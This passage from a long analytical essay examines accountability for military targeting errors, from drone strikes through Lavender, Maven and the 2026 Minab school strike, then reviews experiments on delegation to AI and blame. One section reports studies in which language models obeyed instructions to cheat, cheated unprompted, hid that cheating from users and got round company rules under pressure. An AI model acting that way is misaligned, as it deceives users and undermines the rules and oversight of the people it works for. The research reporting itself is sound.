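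Outside Afghanistan and Iraq, much more senior officials approved the targets. Jo Becker and Scott Shane of The New York Times reported in May 2012 that more than 100 security officials met by video link to review suspects' biographies and recommend names. President Obama then approved each name, as well as every strike in Yemen and Somalia and the riskiest ones in Pakistan. Everyone involved knew who had decided, which is the opposite of Arendt's rule by Nobody. But accountability also needs a forum that can question the decision. When the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen on the list, sued in 2010, a federal judge dismissed the case. In 2014, after a drone had killed al-Awlaki, another judge dismissed a second suit.

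In what officials called signature strikes, the CIA or the military attacked people without needing to know their names, because their behaviour matched a pattern, such as armed men gathering at a compound that militants used. Becker and Shane report a joke at the State Department that the CIA saw three men doing jumping jacks and thought it had found a training camp. A pattern works like an actuarial score without the numbers, and neither is trustworthy without a record of how often it was right.

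The way officials counted the dead made such a record hard to get. According to Becker and Shane, the administration counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent. Suppose a strike kills ten men, four of them militants. The report then shows ten militants and no civilians, so the pattern appears to have been right about all ten. As with the trucks in Laos, the people running the operation produced the figures used to judge it.

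The government later denied that it counted this way. In July 2016 the Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities from 2009 to 2015 had killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 civilians. The Director also acknowledged that outside groups put the number of civilians killed between 200 and slightly more than 900. Those groups depended on press reports and witnesses in places that few reporters could reach. The government had secret intelligence but published no list of strikes that anyone could use to check its totals.

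### Reforms of 2009, 2013 and 2022

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the coalition commander in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive that sharply limited air strikes on homes. It was among the simplest reforms and has the best evidence behind it. The United Nations mission there attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Civilian deaths from air strikes fell from 359 in 2009 to 171 in 2010, even though more foreign troops were arriving and the number of civilians killed by insurgents rose from 1,630 to 2,080 between those years.

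Comparing one year with the next can't separate the directive's effect from everything else that changed. But the decline was large, and it was steepest in the kind of attack McChrystal had restricted. He changed what commanders were allowed to do rather than adding another reviewer to the old rule. Some soldiers complained that the limits put them in danger. Coalition deaths rose in 2010, but so did troop numbers and the amount of fighting, so the totals can't show whether those soldiers were right.

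In May 2013 Obama signed guidance for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. It required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be injured or killed. The second condition was much stricter than the law of war, which permits civilian deaths that are not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Its effect is hard to measure because both strikes and civilian deaths in Pakistan were already falling well before 2013, according to counts by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

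The standard also depended on what analysts could see. People can be nearly certain that no civilians are present and still be wrong, particularly when their evidence is that nobody has seen one. In January 2015 an American strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan border killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. Officials said they had watched the compound for hundreds of hours and had no sign that hostages were inside.

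Misidentification remained the central problem. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. Legal reviews and blast damage estimates do little to prevent these incidents, because both rely on the file to identify the target. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Crootof attributes the strike to confirmation bias, saying the operators read ambiguous behaviour as evidence for what they already believed.

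A year later the Pentagon published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It then adopted a formal policy, hired about 166 people and set up offices to study past mistakes and apply the lessons to operations. The plan rested partly on military self-interest. The experts Crootof cites found that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians. This counts against the idea that every precaution makes missions less effective, though it doesn't prove that caution caused the success, because better intelligence would both reduce civilian harm and help missions succeed.

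The approach had some history. Ceasefire (2025), a civilian rights group, credits Larry Lewis, the lead analyst of the military's Joint Civilian Casualty Study, with the first data-based work on protecting civilians in conflict. That work combined military records with public sources. From Laos to the drone campaign, the people who ran an operation also supplied most of the evidence about its results, and comparing the two kinds of source addresses that weakness. No one knows whether the 2022 plan would have reduced deaths, because the Pentagon scrapped its policies and cut its posts before the war with Iran began in 2026.

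## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly used software to propose people for its target list. US forces used software in Somalia to find people and vehicles in drone video, and in Iran to recommend places to bomb. According to every published account, a person still approved the strikes, so all three uses count as decision support. But the tasks differ, and a tool that suits one may be useless or dangerous for another.

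### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to pick out suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said Lavender learned the traits of known militants from surveillance data, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise a person's rating.

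According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred and judged about 90 per cent correct. After that, officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. Some of the sources also said the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant.

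If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review the list in about 206 hours. Checking that the target is male would remove any women but none of the wrongly marked men, so it could do little about most of the errors. The 90 per cent accuracy rate measured only whether the software had picked a militant. If other staff then found the right home nine times in ten, only 81 per cent of strikes would be aimed at a militant's home.

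The Israeli military denied the report. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

Part of this dispute is about wording, because a database that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants could fit both descriptions. The Guardian also found a recording of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence officer described using machine learning to find Hamas members and said that people made the final decisions. The two sides also disagree about a matter of fact, namely how carefully officers checked. Reporters could test Cigna's denial against internal records of how long its doctors spent on claims, but the Israeli military has published no such records.

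### Maven in Somalia

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to train algorithms to recognise objects in drone video. Google worked on it until 2018, when it left after protests and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System shows drone, satellite and radar feeds and written reports on one screen, where staff can plan strikes. People call both the algorithms and the platform Maven, so it is easy to confuse the tools US forces had in Somalia in 2017 with those they had in Iran in 2026.

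Software can correctly detect a vehicle without telling a commander who is in it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by the monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, describes the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that American staff had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

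Maven's algorithms reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, after training on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi found that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia increased after Maven arrived, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it.

This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the rules had changed nine months earlier. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which exempted strikes there from Obama's requirement of near certainty that no civilian would be hurt. The number of strikes also grew, from 35 in 2017 to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019, according to US Africa Command. If the average strike had stayed as dangerous, civilian harm would have been 80 per cent higher in 2019 than in 2017.

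The best comparison would use strikes from after the rules changed but before Maven arrived. That period covers only part of 2017 and fewer than 35 strikes, and most strikes cause no reported civilian deaths. The United States also keeps secret how many strikes Maven's algorithms assisted, so researchers can compare periods but not strikes with and without the software. They therefore can't rule out that Maven spared some civilians while the looser rules endangered more. But anyone who claims that the software made strikes safer should have evidence, and the Somali record doesn't provide it.

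### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Parents were hurrying there to take their children home, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force. It had once been part of the base, but a wall had separated it since 2016, Polskie Radio reports, citing The New York Times. According to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it was one of more than 30 schools of that name for children whose families had close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. That may be why it was next to a base, but the pupils were civilians. A December 2025 satellite image examined by Amnesty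 International (2026) shows people in front of the building and what appears to be new paint on its walls.

Several kinds of evidence point to the United States. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school that day, and Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, writes that only the United States fires Tomahawks in this war. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who runs American operations in the region as head of US Central Command, said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American attack. The United States has gone no further in accepting responsibility.

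A fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022 concluded that the school building was the missiles' intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian protection, called the strikes "perfectly precise" and thought misidentification was the most likely explanation.

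Sources disagree about what the Americans thought the building was. One person told The Washington Post that it was listed as a factory and approved as a target. Another knew of an arms depot in the area but wasn't sure whether the missiles had hit the wrong building or officials had mistaken the school for the depot. Later reports describe the target as a naval or Revolutionary Guard facility. Given the UN mission's finding, it is more likely that the school was mislabeled than that it was hit by a missile meant for the building next door.

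### Why the death tolls differ

| Source | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, quoted on 11 March | At least 175 | Many of them children |
| Iranian state media, quoted in September | 168 | Most of them children |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, 7 parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician |
| UN mission | 157 | 123 children |
| Airwars | At least 157 | Includes a pharmacy beside the school |

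Outsiders could not easily check the early numbers. AFP's *What we know about the strike on an Iran school* (2026) explains that foreign media need explicit approval from the Iranian authorities to report outside Tehran, and that AFP reporters could not reach the site. Early counts after an explosion can also include missing people who turn up alive, or include one victim twice. Such errors could explain the drop from 175 to 157, but no source accounts for the difference victim by victim.

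The lower counts are very close. The groups in the prosecutor's list add up to 155, one short of his total. He counted three fewer children than the UN mission and listed one more adult. The remaining disagreement is mostly between state media's figures and the later counts, but in all of them well over a hundred of the dead are children. Airwars (2026) also reports at least 95 people wounded.

### How the error survived

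In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, says the tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The New York Times found that the imagery they used was seven years old.

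The official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Pentagon plans to replace it with an automated system, MARS, but is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

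The analyst's note is a clear case of missing feedback. It also resembles the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, when a government report had the right address but the databases that reviewers used did not. The essay *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* likewise treats the Minab strike as an intelligence error, because the missiles landed so precisely.

Reviewers could still have caught the error in the days before the attack. Albergotti (2026) reports in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people normally review planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they see something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has established whether they did so for Minab. Without a recent image to compare with the old one, a reviewer would have had little reason to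 doubt the entry.

The military also has a process called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is optional, and it isn't clear that anyone used it here. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it before the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes a more troubling CNN report. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". If this is right, people with the power to stop and check went ahead despite the software's correct warning that the information was old.

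### The missing civilian-harm assessment

Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the school before the strike, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about what the specialists were allowed to do.

The Pentagon had hired these specialists under its 2022 plan, which also told staff to use AI tools to reduce the risk to civilians. ProPublica reports that the plan was moving towards full use until Trump officials stalled it in 2025. Crootof, a law professor, writes that the department abandoned the plan and eliminated the posts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. She blames the deaths in Minab on the resulting tolerance of civilian casualties.

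An assessment would probably have found the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, and satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance. A specialist asked to look for civilians at the site could have found the listings or the images within minutes. But if the assessment had only estimated blast damage to neighbouring buildings, the specialist would have taken the target's label as given. And if commanders were already ignoring alerts about old intelligence, they might have ignored a specialist's warning too.

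### People, databases or software

In the days after the strike, many critics blamed AI, particularly Claude, the language model made by Anthropic, which had just quarrelled publicly with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. By mid-March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign were telling Albergotti that the analysts who build target lists were to blame. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than a human-led system, and a simple internet search might have revealed the school.

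In *Kill Chain*, an essay in Artificial Bureaucracy, Kevin Baker also argues that the debate about a chatbot misses the point. He says that people failed to update a database, and that other people built a targeting system fast enough to make that failure deadly. Crootof blames the Pentagon's decision process and warns against blaming the technology even if an inquiry confirms that AI played a part.

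Bloomberg's later report supports much of this and adds to it, citing people involved in the internal review. They said that military records still labelled the school as a Guard facility, and that the Maven Smart System included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had too much confidence in Maven's recommendations.

Bloomberg's account weakens one of Albergotti's points. Albergotti wrote in March that the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets, whereas the school was a fixed site that people had already put on a list. If Bloomberg is right, Maven also helped to choose among fixed sites. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry and spoke months later, so their account of Maven's role is probably the better one, though they too are anonymous.

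The two accounts can both be true. People put the building on the list and left the wrong label on it, and Maven then recommended it because of that label. An American planner in 1999 could have made the same error with paper maps. Maven may have added speed and a second apparent reason to trust the entry. But a recommendation based only on the database is no evidence that the database is right, and staff who treated it as confirmation would have repeated the circular reporting behind the Belgrade bombing.

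Excessive trust in a machine's labels is also older than Maven. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crootof names automation bias as a primary cause. The ship's combat system had marked the airliner with a fighter jet's symbol, and the crew fired despite data that contradicted that label.

But if CNN's sources are also right, automation bias can't be the whole explanation for Minab, because staff accepted the software's recommendation and ignored its warnings. People who simply deferred to machines would have followed both. The staff more likely followed whichever output let them keep to the schedule. This is the default effect, and better software alone would not change it.

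### Conflicting accounts of Claude's role

Nobody has publicly established what Claude did in the Minab case. The Decoder reports that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scans and summarises documents while Maven suggests targets, and says language models are far from able to make targeting decisions. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets. The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon relied on Maven with Claude, but couldn't say whether it had done so for this target.

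The descriptions may differ partly because the system has several parts. If a language model summarises 50 documents about a site and other software uses the summary to rank the site, one official could truthfully say that the language model only summarised, and another that it helped to select the target. The documents the model received, the text it returned and records of how staff used that text would settle this, but the Pentagon has published none of them.

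Albergotti's comparison with an internet search also shows why the model's general ability matters less than the data it can access. The ability to recognise a school in public listings doesn't help if the system gives the model only military records.

### Seconds per decision

Maven's clearest effect is on speed. Bloomberg found that it cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons.

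*Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises so that about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps also aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target.

Twenty people who together make 1,000 decisions in an hour have an average of 72 seconds for each, assuming nobody takes a break and only one person looks at each target.

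| Workload for 20 people | Time for each person's check |
|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions in an hour, one person checks each | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 decisions in an hour, two people check each | 36 seconds |
| 1,000 decisions in 24 hours, one person checks each | About 29 minutes |

The first two rows use an exercise goal, and nobody has shown that staff worked at that rate in Iran. The last row spreads The Decoder's figure of 1,000 suggested targets over the first day and assumes that 20 people were on duty throughout, though nobody has published the real staffing number. Staff had prepared many of the targets before the war, so they may have had days for some and almost no time for others.

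So the evidence doesn't show that a reviewer had only 72 seconds for the school. It also isn't clear that more time would have helped, because a reviewer who spent half an hour on a seven-year-old image might have made the same decision. A current map might have revealed the school within two minutes. More time helps a reviewer who has another source to check and the authority to remove the target.

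Faster targeting can kill more people by mistake even if the error rate stays the same. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days and that human oversight of lethal decisions lacked funds. If one target in 200 is dangerously mislabeled, attacking 3,000 targets means 15 strikes on mislabeled ones, while attacking 300 means one or two.

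### The unpublished inquiry

Central Command looked into the strike within days. On 11 March The New York Times reported the preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, and officials attributed the strike to human error. The Pentagon then opened an inquiry by investigators from outside Central Command, who submitted their findings in April, according to Egypt Independent.

An official explained the later delay by saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, which is an appeal to the problem of many hands. This may be a fair reason, because an inquiry that stopped at the last reviewer would miss the unconnected databases. But The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon had also put off reviewing the intelligence, the part most likely to show where the error began.

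*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a date.

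That day David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, and American doctrine requires a person to make that decision. But he didn't identify the person or say what they knew. Under Dennis Thompson's tests, responsibility could also extend to people who left the databases unconnected, cut the civilian-harm staff or decided to ignore the alerts.

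The UN mission had meanwhile found, in a report dated 14 September, "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would use. Shalev reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings and accused the Human Rights Council of bias. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) notes that the mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, which makes the accusation of bias hard to apply to this report.

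In their accounts of the UN report, Gulf News quotes a UN statement about indiscriminate attacks, while EconoTimes quotes a different offence, "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Either charge depends on what the people involved knew. Crootof points out that nobody is criminally liable unless someone acts wilfully, and that international law offers the victims of a genuine accident no remedy. CNN's report therefore matters legally as well as morally, because officials who never saw the 2019 note could plead an honest mistake more easily than officials who dismissed repeated warnings that their information was old.

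Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) relies on a different duty, to take all feasible precautions before an attack, and argues that using outdated intelligence breached it. Proving that breach doesn't require showing that anyone meant to hit a school. Crootof proposes compensating civilians harmed in accidents, partly to give armed forces a reason to prevent such accidents.

### More AI in the checks

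The military responded to Minab partly by adding AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven have since made dozens of changes to the system. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in civilian use. The military also added more public information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

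Using public information is probably the most useful of these changes, because commercial maps and business listings are less likely to repeat a mistake in the military's records. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically checking sites against services such as Google Maps could identify doubtful ones for people to examine.

The usefulness of such flags depends on how many are false. Suppose a list has 3,000 targets, 30 of which are civilian sites. A check that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would produce 27 correct warnings and about 149 false ones. Analysts would have to investigate about 176 sites to find the 27, and the check would still miss three. This would be well worth the effort if there were enough staff. But if the commander were in a hurry, people could learn to ignore the flags because more than five would be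 false for every correct one, as officials reportedly ignored the alerts before Minab.

Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select or remove targets on its own. It also can't correct the official database. If an analyst learns from a flag that a building is now a school, somebody still has to change the entry, or the building could appear on the next list. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

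## What experiments show AI adds to older procedures

Experimenters can hold the rules, staff and deadlines constant and change only the tool. They can't do this with real cases, because nobody can rerun the Minab strike without Maven, or the Dutch benefit checks under the same law but without the risk model. Experiments usually involve volunteers and small sums of money, though, so their results are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size in a benefits office or a command centre.

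### Rules, examples and goals

In a common test of honesty, people see a die roll in private and report the number for money. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used this test with ten rolls, paying one cent per point reported. An honest person earns 35 cents on average, while someone who always reports a six earns 60. Behaviour in this task predicts some conduct outside the laboratory, such as fare-dodging.

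The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

| Method | What the person did | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
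| Goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation voluntary. About half of those offered a machine used it, regardless of the method they were given, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment.

To cheat by writing rules, a person has to tell the machine to report a die roll of one as a six, an instruction that nobody can misread, including the person who wrote it. Someone who instead turns a dial towards profit can say, and perhaps believe, that the machine worked out the rest. Robodebt's averaging was an explicit rule, so David Mason could read the plan in 2014 and object that it didn't accord with the law. If officials had told a learning system to recover as much overpaid benefit as possible, Mason would have had no formula to object to, and the Royal Commission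 might have found only a reasonable-sounding goal.

The researchers attribute the result to deniability, but they didn't measure it directly. They asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. Some people may also have seen a middle setting on the dial as a compromise rather than a lie. The result held when the researchers relabeled the two ends of the dial and when they analyzed the reported numbers instead of the categories in the table.

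A larger gap in the evidence is that no participants used the dial to set a goal for a human assistant. We therefore can't tell whether setting a goal for a machine invites more cheating than setting one for staff, as UnitedHealth reportedly did with its 1 per cent target for rehabilitation stays. Deniability also can't easily explain the fall from 95 to 75 per cent among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected. Delegating may loosen people's standards even when they spell everything out. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* reports that delegation also appeared to change people's choices in four social dilemmas, although they kept full control.

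### Who refuses a dishonest instruction

Language models made it possible to give a person and a machine the same written instruction. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the die-roll task, then recruited 975 others to carry them out and offered them a bonus for complying. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. That share did not clearly differ between instructions meant for people and those meant for machines.

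Machine agents obeyed instructions to cheat much more often than people did. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that 42 per cent of the human agents obeyed a request to cheat fully, compared with 93 per cent for GPT-4. In a second game, where participants declared their earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross, 26 per cent of people and 61 per cent of machine agents obeyed requests to declare nothing. Both people and machines almost always obeyed instructions to be honest.

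Warnings helped, but a general reminder about fairness and integrity helped less than a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A company would have to write such a ban for every kind of cheating it could foresee, and a manager who wanted the cheating would leave the ban out.

The four models in these tests (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer tests mostly measure instead whether AI agents cheat when nobody has asked them to. *CheatBench* (2026) found cheating rates from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Telling agents not to cheat often reduced the rate, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after a reminder to submit its own work. So newer models don't all behave like the older ones, and the choice of model matters a lot.

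When a model cheats without being asked to, its user may also get no feedback about it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. Models cheated in 264 episodes and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of them (27 per cent). What models said they would do in written dilemmas also poorly predicted what they did, so an agency that chose a model by questionnaire might learn little about how it would behave.

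Compliance with office rules can suffer in the same way. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) studied purchasing assistants whose company required a certified supplier even though an uncertified one was cheaper. Under pressure to complete the task, agents found ways around the rule. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) examines conflicts between a company's interests and the law, and likewise reports a gap in the models' training. These settings resemble Robodebt, where a savings target competed with a legal requirement, more closely than a die roll does.

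### Blame after delegation

People could use a delegate to avoid blame long before they could delegate to software. In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), one player, the dictator, chose between a fair and an unfair split of 20 points among four players. The fair split gave everyone five points, while the unfair one gave nine each to the dictator and a partner and one each to the other two players. The dictator could also delegate the choice to the partner, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One of the other two players could then spend a point to deduct up to seven points from the others. In a separate version, the dictator could leave the choice to a die.

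| Who made the unfair choice | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Partner, after the dictator delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Die, after the dictator delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to the partner cut the dictator's punishment by about 70 per cent. Dictators seem to have expected this, because 56 per cent delegated when the losers could punish them, compared with 17 per cent when the losers couldn't. When groups played ten rounds, the losers didn't learn to punish delegators more, and dictators delegated increasingly often.

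Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people assign responsibility according to how much each act raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose everyone puts the chance of an unfair split at 20 per cent, and the dictator raises it to 40 per cent by delegating the choice to a partner. If the partner then chooses the unfair split, the partner has added 60 percentage points to the dictator's 20, and so bears three-quarters of the responsibility.

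On this measure a die bears no responsibility, so a dictator who uses one should bear all of it. Yet in that version of the game, the losers took 4.64 points from dictators who chose the unfair split openly and only 2.98 from those who let the die decide. Dictators who used the die were punished less even though there was nobody else to blame. By Naumov and Tao's counterfactual test, the dictator is responsible in every row of the table, because the dictator could always have guaranteed the fair split.

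The evidence on delegating to machines is less consistent. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, had 149 players solve puzzles that determined somebody else's payment. Each could rely on their own answers or on those of another person or an algorithm, and the algorithm made as many mistakes as the people did. After a bad result, the person affected treated players who had relied on the algorithm about 44 euro cents more generously than players who had relied on themselves. For players who had relied on another person, the difference was only about 10 cents.

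Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment, because only the first difference was statistically significant. But the relevant test is whether the two differences differ from each other, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a gap this large between them would appear by chance about one time in five. The players also didn't use the algorithm significantly more often than they used another person. Hüholt (2026), by contrast, found that people were more willing to delegate a moral decision to an AI than to a person.

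Other experiments found that AI did little or nothing to reduce people's responsibility. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), people who shared a decision with a machine felt no less responsible or guilty than people who shared it with another person. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people assigned slightly less responsibility for a selfish choice to an AI adviser than to a human one. According to the published abstract, people punished the person who followed the advice equally whether it came from an AI or a human.

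One group of studies even found that working with AI increases the blame a person gets. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 people judged a two-member bank lending team that had, for example, discriminated against applicants. They rated the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI. This held even when participants imagined being that person. The apparent reason is that they thought the AI had less freedom to choose. The result fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, but the researchers didn't preregister the studies and the participants only imagined the situation.

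Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask about blame. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises experiments in which people blamed an AI more if it seemed human. The company's share of the blame fell when participants had to divide a fixed total among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. People can therefore blame an AI more without blaming anyone else less. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) also found that people blamed whichever party broke a norm, human or machine, but blaming one party more reduced the blame for the other.

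American courts often require shares of fault to add up to a fixed total. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping call with a cloned voice. About 36 per cent blamed the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked for a new division. Where jurors had blamed the AI, they moved some of its share to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the method of calculation.

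If a victim has lost $100,000 and the jury moves five percentage points of fault to her, most simple schemes would reduce her compensation by $5,000, and she would get nothing in a state with a strict contributory negligence rule.

AI seems to shield public bodies from blame less than their critics fear. In a Dutch survey experiment with 2,483 people, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* found that citizens held organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. But they assigned more responsibility when the organisation had built the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. Outsourcing an algorithm's development may therefore reduce an agency's blame more than replacing staff with an algorithm does.

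### When people follow the machine

Albright's explanation of the default effect in Kentucky's bail decisions assumes that judges expect less blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested whether the public assigns blame this way in two preregistered experiments with three representative American samples. They found no support for this pattern, whether the judge agreed or disagreed with the algorithm. Judges may still fear more blame for departing from a recommendation, since a newspaper or an election opponent can do them more damage than the average survey respondent. If so, the default effect depends partly on a mistaken belief about the public.

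Automation bias can occur without fear of blame. Researchers studied it in flight simulators in the 1990s. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students with a usually reliable aid missed problems it didn't flag and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Students without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

Language models can cause similar errors. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, doctors who had completed AI training were free to ignore a model's advice, but they made less accurate diagnoses when some of it was deliberately wrong than when all of it was right.

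In three public administration experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. The last experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. The childcare benefits affair may have made them wary, but the two earlier experiments, with other participants, had the same result.

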